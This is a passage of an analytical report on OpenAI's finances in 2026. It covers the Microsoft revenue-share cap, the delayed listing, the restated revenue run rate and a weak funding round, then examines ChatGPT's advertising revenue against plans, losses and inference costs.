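There is little evidence that the ads raised OpenAI's valuation, though. If the $830 billion included the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI hoped to raise, the company was seeking a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, the same amount investors agreed to in February. The announcement may have helped OpenAI defend that valuation, or investors may have expected ads already.

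Neither Amazon's filing nor SoftBank's announcement mentions advertising, but SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, praised OpenAI's "unparalleled global user base", and ads are a way to earn money from those users. Amazon and Nvidia probably needed less persuading to invest, since they also stood to sell more computing.

### The revenue share with Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue under their partnership (Quartz, 2026). On 27 April 2026 the companies capped the total, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. The payments continue at the same percentage through 2030 unless they reach the cap first. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from them.

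OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the cap on their revenue-sharing. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) cites The Information for the $38 billion figure. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives OpenAI's estimated saving as $97 billion through 2030.

OpenAI will get hardly any of that saving before 2028. At 20 percent, it would owe Microsoft about $7 billion on the $35 billion of revenue it expects for 2026 and $21 billion on the $105 billion it hopes for in 2027, a total of $28 billion. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI will reach it in 2028 and keep all its revenue from then on. If revenue falls short, it will reach the cap later and save less.

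The new terms may have cost OpenAI a little in the short run, since it lost the payments from Microsoft. Those payments were small, because everything Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025 came to $303 million. The cap improved OpenAI's long-term forecasts more, and Reuters notes that it could strengthen the company's case to investors before a listing.

### The delayed stock market listing

A listing would let OpenAI raise money from the general public and require it to publish its accounts regularly. In January 2026 OpenAI was aiming to list in late 2026 or early 2027. Altman told CNBC in February that the company was "open to going public at the right time", and in May some executives still thought it could list by the end of the year. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, which lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it.

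The company has since moved the date to the first half of 2027, according to the Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic went public first, in November. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Faisal puts the amount raised at more than $100 billion. The valuation was below the $2 trillion investors had at first expected, but by 4 December the shares were trading 45 percent above their starting price, which would value Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion. This could help OpenAI by showing that the public will buy shares in an AI company, but it also gives investors an alternative with published accounts and much smaller losses. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser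 from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

### Whether the run rate was $70 billion or $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July. Nine days later, Axios corrected the figure to $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). A source also told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion (*OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*).

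Sales had not fallen, although Landymore describes the change as a plummet. OpenAI's revenue had been recalculated using Anthropic's method, which counts partner sales at full price, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 cost. On some partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $70 it receives. Both companies end up with $70, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. According to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted by Mills, the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

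Partners would have to keep a large share of sales to explain a $20 billion gap. Even if OpenAI made every sale through a partner, the partners would have to keep 29 percent of the price. Because OpenAI sells most ChatGPT subscriptions itself, they would have to keep much more than that on average. Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models may account for part of the gap, since Microsoft has not paid OpenAI a share of them since April.

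The lower figure fits OpenAI's actual revenue. If the annual run rate grew 70 percent to $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. The average over the quarter would then be about $40 billion, which matches the $10 billion OpenAI took in that quarter. So the rapid growth Axios reported was real, even though the $70 billion was not comparable with OpenAI's earlier figures.

The method matters to anyone deciding what to pay for OpenAI's shares. In September the company was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times a run rate of $70 billion but 28 times a run rate of $50 billion.

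### Flat revenue and a smaller funding round

OpenAI's growth has stalled since September, after quarterly revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies a target of about $62 billion.

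The Journal's sources blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. The reception can explain only part of the stall, because the model came out in mid-November, about six weeks into the two flat months. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders also say customers have not been spending more.

Two months are too few to establish a trend, and the run rate is partly a forecast. Landymore writes that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini. But even a short stall makes OpenAI's 2027 revenue forecast harder to meet, because that forecast requires an average run rate more than twice the present one.

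Investors have become more cautious too. In September OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion. After weak demand it lowered the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Faisal reports that by early December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

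Those investors complained about OpenAI's cash burn and how little they could see of its finances. They were also reluctant partly because AI shares had fallen generally and investors feared stricter regulation after the US midterm elections. The new valuation is still almost 50 percent higher than in March. Investors who refuse to pay $1.4 trillion may think the price is too high without expecting the company to fail.

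OpenAI can afford a disappointing round for now. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which is close to what the other figures imply. Adding $122 billion from the March round and $11 billion from the new one to a starting balance of $25 billion to $40 billion, then subtracting $45 billion of cash burn, leaves $113 billion to $128 billion at the end of 2026. The match suggests that Nvidia and SoftBank have paid most or all of their installments.

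OpenAI forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in cash in 2027, a rate at which $130 billion would last more than three years. If revenue that year reached only the $62 billion OpenAI had forecast in February and spending did not fall, the money would last about 19 months.

OpenAI replied to the Journal that it was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. It listed advertising first among its growing businesses, before cybersecurity, and said it was "scaling rapidly". With revenue flat and a funding round still open, the company was now using its ads to argue that it would grow, whatever part they had played in the previous winter's talks.

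## What the advertisements have earned

ChatGPT's ads reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion in less than seven months, but they will probably earn less than half of what OpenAI told investors to expect for 2026. The company has published only run rates, so outsiders have to estimate how much it has collected.

### From one country to dozens

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Equivalent per month |
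|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $8 million |
| Late August | $1 billion | $83 million |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | $167 million |
| 30 November (Cyber Monday) | $3 billion | $250 million |

The pilot reached an annualized rate of $100 million in under two months, Axios reported in April. Some coverage later treated the $100 million as money already earned. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report as suggesting that OpenAI "banked" that much in six weeks, while Emarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) describes the figure as an annualized pace. At that pace, OpenAI would bring in less than $12 million in six weeks.

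OpenAI first sold ads through its own staff, agencies and other partners. In April it began charging per click for some ads and tested Ads Manager, a tool that lets companies set up and pay for their own campaigns. It opened Ads Manager more widely in May. OpenAI wrote that small and medium-sized businesses made up "a material share of the business" by the end of August.

Prices fell over the same months. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports a drop from $60 to $25 per thousand views within weeks. "Collapses" is a strong word, since $25 was still well above the usual price on Meta's platforms. OpenAI also needed lower prices to attract companies that couldn't spend $200,000 on an experiment. It had thousands of advertisers by June and tens of thousands by August.

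In March OpenAI announced its first foreign pilots, in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August the ads had also started in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. They reached 31 European markets that month, where companies could at first buy them only through selected agencies, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI let companies in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa buy ads directly.

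Counts of the countries with ChatGPT ads differ. OpenAI said "over 40" on 31 August. Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) counts 63 countries listed for advertisers by 24 September, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives 89 for August. Some counts may cover countries where people see the ads, and others countries where companies can buy them.

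The $1 billion run rate excludes the free credits OpenAI had given many advertisers to spend on ChatGPT ads, the company told AdExchanger for *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 advertisers, they were spending an average of at most $50,000 a year each, a quarter of the minimum spend in the original pilot.

In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) concludes that OpenAI isn't really repeating the two companies' rise, although it would like to. One difference is that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users before it showed its first ad. With an audience that large, a company can reach $1 billion in ad revenue by earning little more than a dollar per user, so fast revenue growth is weak evidence that the ads work well.

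### The Cyber Monday figure

Friar gave the $2 billion and $3 billion figures at an industry event in early December. She warned that the higher one came from a single peak shopping day, according to InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A day at the $3 billion rate brings in about $8.2 million, compared with $5.5 million at the $2 billion rate, so the apparent $1 billion jump represents less than $3 million in extra revenue on that day.

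The $2 billion rate better reflects the state of the business. If OpenAI reached it in mid-November, ad revenue had doubled in about two and a half months. That is growth of roughly 30 percent a month, down from nearly 60 percent a month between late March and late August. Part of the autumn growth may be seasonal, because shops advertise more before Christmas.

Ads still made up only about 4 percent of OpenAI's total run rate of roughly $50 billion. Ad revenue could double without noticeably changing that total, so OpenAI could truthfully describe its ad business as growing fast even while its overall revenue was flat.

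### How much OpenAI collected in 2026

OpenAI planned for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026. If monthly revenue rose in a straight line from zero on 9 February to $83 million at the end of August, OpenAI would have earned roughly $280 million by then, an average of about $42 million a month. To meet the plan, it would have needed another $2.2 billion in the last four months of the year, or about $555 million a month.

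Digiday's own estimate is slightly higher, at $330 million by the end of August. That figure fits a steady rise from 1 January, more than five weeks before the first ad appeared. Digiday calculates that revenue would then have had to average $541 million a month for the year to total $2.5 billion. The annual run rate would have had to reach about $12 billion by the end of December, but even on Cyber Monday it was a quarter of that.

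Assuming linear growth probably overstates early revenue, because it implies a run rate of over $200 million in late March, about twice what OpenAI reported. If revenue instead grew by a constant percentage each month from late March, the total by the end of August was only about $175 million.

| Period in 2026 | Lower estimate ($ million) | Higher estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 31 August | 175 | 280 |
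| 1 September to mid-November | 310 | 310 |
| Mid-November to 31 December | 250 | 375 |
| Total | 735 | 965 |

The second row is based on a steady rise in the run rate from $1 billion to $2 billion. In the third row, the lower estimate uses a constant rate of $2 billion, and the higher one uses a constant rate of $3 billion, the Cyber Monday level. On these assumptions, OpenAI will earn about 30 to 40 percent of what it planned.

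Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, wrote at the end of August that meeting the target would be "all but impossible", and later figures support his view. The plan Axios described was for revenue during 2026, and by that measure OpenAI will miss the target by a wide margin. Some articles instead compare the target with OpenAI's run rate, which could still reach $2.5 billion by the end of the year.

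### The plan for $100 billion

| Year | Planned ad revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 | |
| 2027 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 2028 | 25 | 2.3 |
| 2029 | 53 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 100 | 1.9 |

The five years add up to $191.5 billion. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had hoped to earn about $110 billion from free users over the same period, including any commissions on sales. It had therefore raised its target by about three-quarters before it had much experience selling ads.

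The shortfall in 2026 makes the 2027 target harder to reach. To earn $11 billion from ads in 2027, OpenAI would have to multiply its 2026 ad revenue by between 11 and 15, rather than by the 4.4 it had planned. If its ad run rate is $2.5 billion at the start of 2027, that rate will have to grow by about 23 percent every month, reaching around $30 billion by the end of the year. That is slower than its growth this autumn, but growth rates usually fall as a business gets bigger, and OpenAI's ad growth has already slowed.

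Digiday calculates a slower path, in which ad revenue roughly triples every year to reach $100 billion in 2030. Revenue would be only $3.2 billion in 2027 and $10 billion in 2028, less than half of the plan in both years. OpenAI could in theory fall far behind in the near term and still reach the 2030 figure, but it would have much less money for the data center bills due before then.

Emarketer is much more pessimistic, forecasting that US spending on ads in AI chatbots will reach only $5.41 billion in 2030. AdExchanger presents this as a forecast for OpenAI, but it covers all chatbots and only the US, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's planned $100 billion in ad revenue. If half of that revenue came from the US, that half would still be about nine times Emarketer's figure for the whole US market.

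Emarketer's forecast may well be too low, since OpenAI's worldwide run rate is already more than a third of it. Emarketer also expects faster growth in AI search, a broader category that includes Google's and Microsoft's products. According to Axios, it forecasts that AI search will grow from 0.7 percent of US search advertising to 13.6 percent in 2029. OpenAI would have to share that money with companies that already have large sales forces and long relationships with advertisers.

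### Revenue per user

The plan assumes that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, so $100 billion would be about $36 per user per year. The amount would be closer to $40 if the 8.5 percent of users whom OpenAI expected to pay saw no ads, but Go subscribers do see them. OpenAI's earlier forecast assumed only $15 per free user in 2030.

Ads now bring in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $1.70 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI therefore needs 2.3 times as many users and more than 20 times as much ad revenue from each.

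User growth is the easier part, though it may no longer be the company's priority. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its employees to concentrate on raising short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base. That could help ad revenue next year but slow the growth of the audience on which the 2030 target depends.

Google and Meta show that earning $36 per user is possible. *Monday Briefing*, a marketing newsletter by James, reports that Emarketer expects Meta to earn $243.46 billion from advertising in 2026 and Google $239.54 billion. Each company would need more than 6.5 billion users, about four-fifths of everyone alive, for its revenue per user to be as low as $36, so both must already earn more than that. If each reaches about 4 billion people, it earns around $60 per person, and ChatGPT would need to earn about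 60 percent of that.

Emarketer's market shares for the two companies imply a total ad market of about $908 billion. OpenAI's 2030 target is 11 percent of that, although the market will presumably have grown by then.

ChatGPT has less room for ads than a social network, which can place one after every few posts for as long as someone keeps scrolling. At $25 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show each weekly user about 1,450 ads a year, or four a day, to earn $36 per user. Many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day, so they would have to see more than four on the days they do.

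The alternative is for OpenAI to charge advertisers higher prices. People tell ChatGPT a lot about what they want, so its ads might lead to more purchases and be worth more per view. But many of the additional 1.5 billion users would have to come from poorer countries, where advertisers generally pay less.

### Ads compared with losses and spending

At the $1 billion run rate, ads bring in $250 million a quarter, or 2.3 percent of the $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss OpenAI reported to investors for the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly ad revenue is 4.6 percent of that loss at the $2 billion rate and 6.9 percent at the Cyber Monday rate. These percentages overstate how much the ads offset the loss, because they treat all ad revenue as profit.

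Ads can explain only a small part of the $3.3 billion rise in OpenAI's total revenue from the second quarter to the third, although Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, suggests that the higher revenue came from OpenAI breaking its promise about ads. Even if ads had earned nothing in the second quarter and $250 million in the third, they would account for less than 8 percent of the rise.

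Ads look far more important in OpenAI's plans for 2030. The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win* cites a February 2026 forecast of $280 billion in total revenue for 2030. OpenAI expected a cash surplus of $39 billion, which implies spending of about $240 billion. Ad revenue of $100 billion would pay for roughly 40 percent of that spending.

If the February forecast included this ad plan, the surplus depended entirely on it. Without the ads, OpenAI would burn about $41 billion in 2030, assuming that 80 percent of ad revenue remains after the costs of selling and showing ads.

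OpenAI also expected most of its ad revenue to come after 2028. It forecast $38.5 billion through that year, a fifth of the five-year total of $191.5 billion. In February it expected to burn $167 billion over the same three years, even after counting its new business lines. The five-year ad total equals about a third of the $600 billion that OpenAI then planned to spend on compute through 2030, or 22 percent of the $856 billion in its July presentation.

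### Whether ads pay for free users

OpenAI planned to spend $4.8 billion on inference for free users in 2026. Estimated ad revenue for the year would cover 15 to 20 percent of that. The $2 billion ad run rate would cover about 42 percent, so the average free user still costs more to serve than advertisers pay to reach them.

This comparison is rough. Inference cost more than OpenAI had planned in 2025, and may have done so again. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the ad business, and it includes revenue from ads shown to Go subscribers, whose inference is not part of the $4.8 billion. Accounting for any of these would reduce the share of inference costs that ads cover.

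The average also hides differences between countries. Ads have run longest in the US, where advertisers pay well, and many users elsewhere may not have seen any yet. Ads may already cover the inference costs of some American free users. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this, and has said only that advertisers outside the US provide a growing share of revenue.

Ads could cover the computing cost of free users once they reach a run rate of about $5 billion, which would happen in early 2027 at this autumn's rate of growth. The ad revenue OpenAI has planned for 2030, as described to investors, is nearly 20 times the $5.1 billion it expected free inference to cost that year. Most of that revenue would therefore pay for training, staff and other costs, or become profit.

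### Lost users and paid upgrades

Ads can also affect OpenAI's finances by changing how many people use ChatGPT or subscribe to it. The company has not published how many people left because of ads, accepted fewer messages to turn them off, or upgraded to avoid them.

Ads have not obviously slowed ChatGPT's growth. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion in the latest count, and its number of paying users also rose. But OpenAI released new models and features in the same months, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads. A proper test would compare similar people who did and did not see ads. OpenAI could have run one, because it introduced ads at different times in different countries.

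If ads lead even a small share of users to subscribe, those subscriptions could matter more than the ads. Someone who upgrades from the Free tier to Plus in the US pays $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from about 140 average users. If only 0.7 percent of users upgraded to Plus at that price to avoid ads, the subscriptions would add as much revenue as the ads do at their $2 billion rate. But subscribers tend to cost more to serve, so profit would rise by less.

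When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses less than $2 a year in ad revenue, along with the chance that the user will subscribe later. About 8 percent of weekly users now pay, so that chance is probably worth more than the ad revenue.

### How well the ads work

Few results have been published, and most come from sources with a commercial interest. The agency results below come from MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), and the other two come from OpenAI's August announcement.

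| Result | Who measured it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percent of views led to a click, and nobody bought | Peter Jaffray of the Canadian agency Choice OMG | One small campaign in two provinces |
| Clicks up more than 50 percent and the click rate up 108 percent on the first day of a new bidding method | Evan Engler of the agency Common Thread Collective | One client, one day, and no sales figures |
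| $3 of sales for every $1 spent on ads over 28 days | An unnamed online retailer | OpenAI chose the example |
| More than 80 percent of visits from ads came from new customers | An unnamed technology partner of OpenAI | OpenAI chose the example |

Jaffray said he would normally expect a click rate of about 2 percent from search ads. He had no complaint about the ads' low price, and the clicks came from real people. The campaign was small and drew few clicks, so a lack of buyers could be partly bad luck.

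Engler's numbers are harder to interpret. He also reported that the price per click was 19 percent lower than usual and the price per view 17 percent lower. But if the click rate doubled while each view became cheaper, the price per click should have fallen by about 60 percent. He may have measured these changes against different periods or campaigns. He wrote that the new bidding method made ChatGPT competitive with Meta and Google, but acknowledged that his clients spent very different amounts on the three, which makes them hard to compare directly.

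The retailer's threefold return also doesn't show that its ads were profitable. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would earn 90 cents on the $3 of sales from each dollar of advertising, a loss of 10 cents. Some of the retailer's customers might also have bought without seeing an ad. To find out, an advertiser has to withhold ads from a comparable group and see how much that group buys.

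Advertisers told AdExchanger that they wanted this kind of measurement most. Rajeev Nair, a co-founder of the measurement company Lifesight, which also advertises in ChatGPT, called the platform "very rudimentary" because advertisers had limited ability to track purchases and choose audiences. He said Lifesight needed about six months of data to work out how ChatGPT ads affect sales made through other channels. Until then, he expected advertisers to keep paying for the ads from their experimental budgets. Nair sells measurement tools, so he benefits if advertisers think they need them, but several agencies made similar complaints.

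Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till said that agencies had no single place to manage several clients' campaigns. He also found the targeting instructions unhelpful. Advertisers can describe in ordinary language which conversations they want to reach, but OpenAI gave them little advice beyond telling them not to just enter keywords. Victor Batista of Jellyfish, another agency, noted the lack of data on competitors, which brands use to judge whether their own results are good.

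The same article includes two more favorable views, though neither source gave figures. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said conversations in ChatGPT reveal what people intend to buy and had brought brands additional sales. Emil Dewy of M+C Saatchi Performance saw stronger intent than with ordinary display ads, such as website banners, but said advertisers would treat ChatGPT as optional until it offered more ways to optimize campaigns.

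OpenAI has fixed some of the early problems. It now offers advertisers tracking code for their websites and a way to send back purchase data, and by August it worked with more than 50 technology and measurement partners. Emarketer reports that it has introduced ads for smaller businesses that cost nothing unless they produce a result the advertiser can verify. That moves some of the risk of a failed campaign from the advertiser to OpenAI.

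The evidence on users' trust comes almost entirely from OpenAI. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact" on trust, but in August it wrote only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" during the global rollout. The later wording is weaker, because a measure can fall a little and still be strong. OpenAI published no figures either time and did not explain how it measured trust. The low dismissal rate it reported in March is also ambiguous, because people who ignore an ad don't dismiss it.
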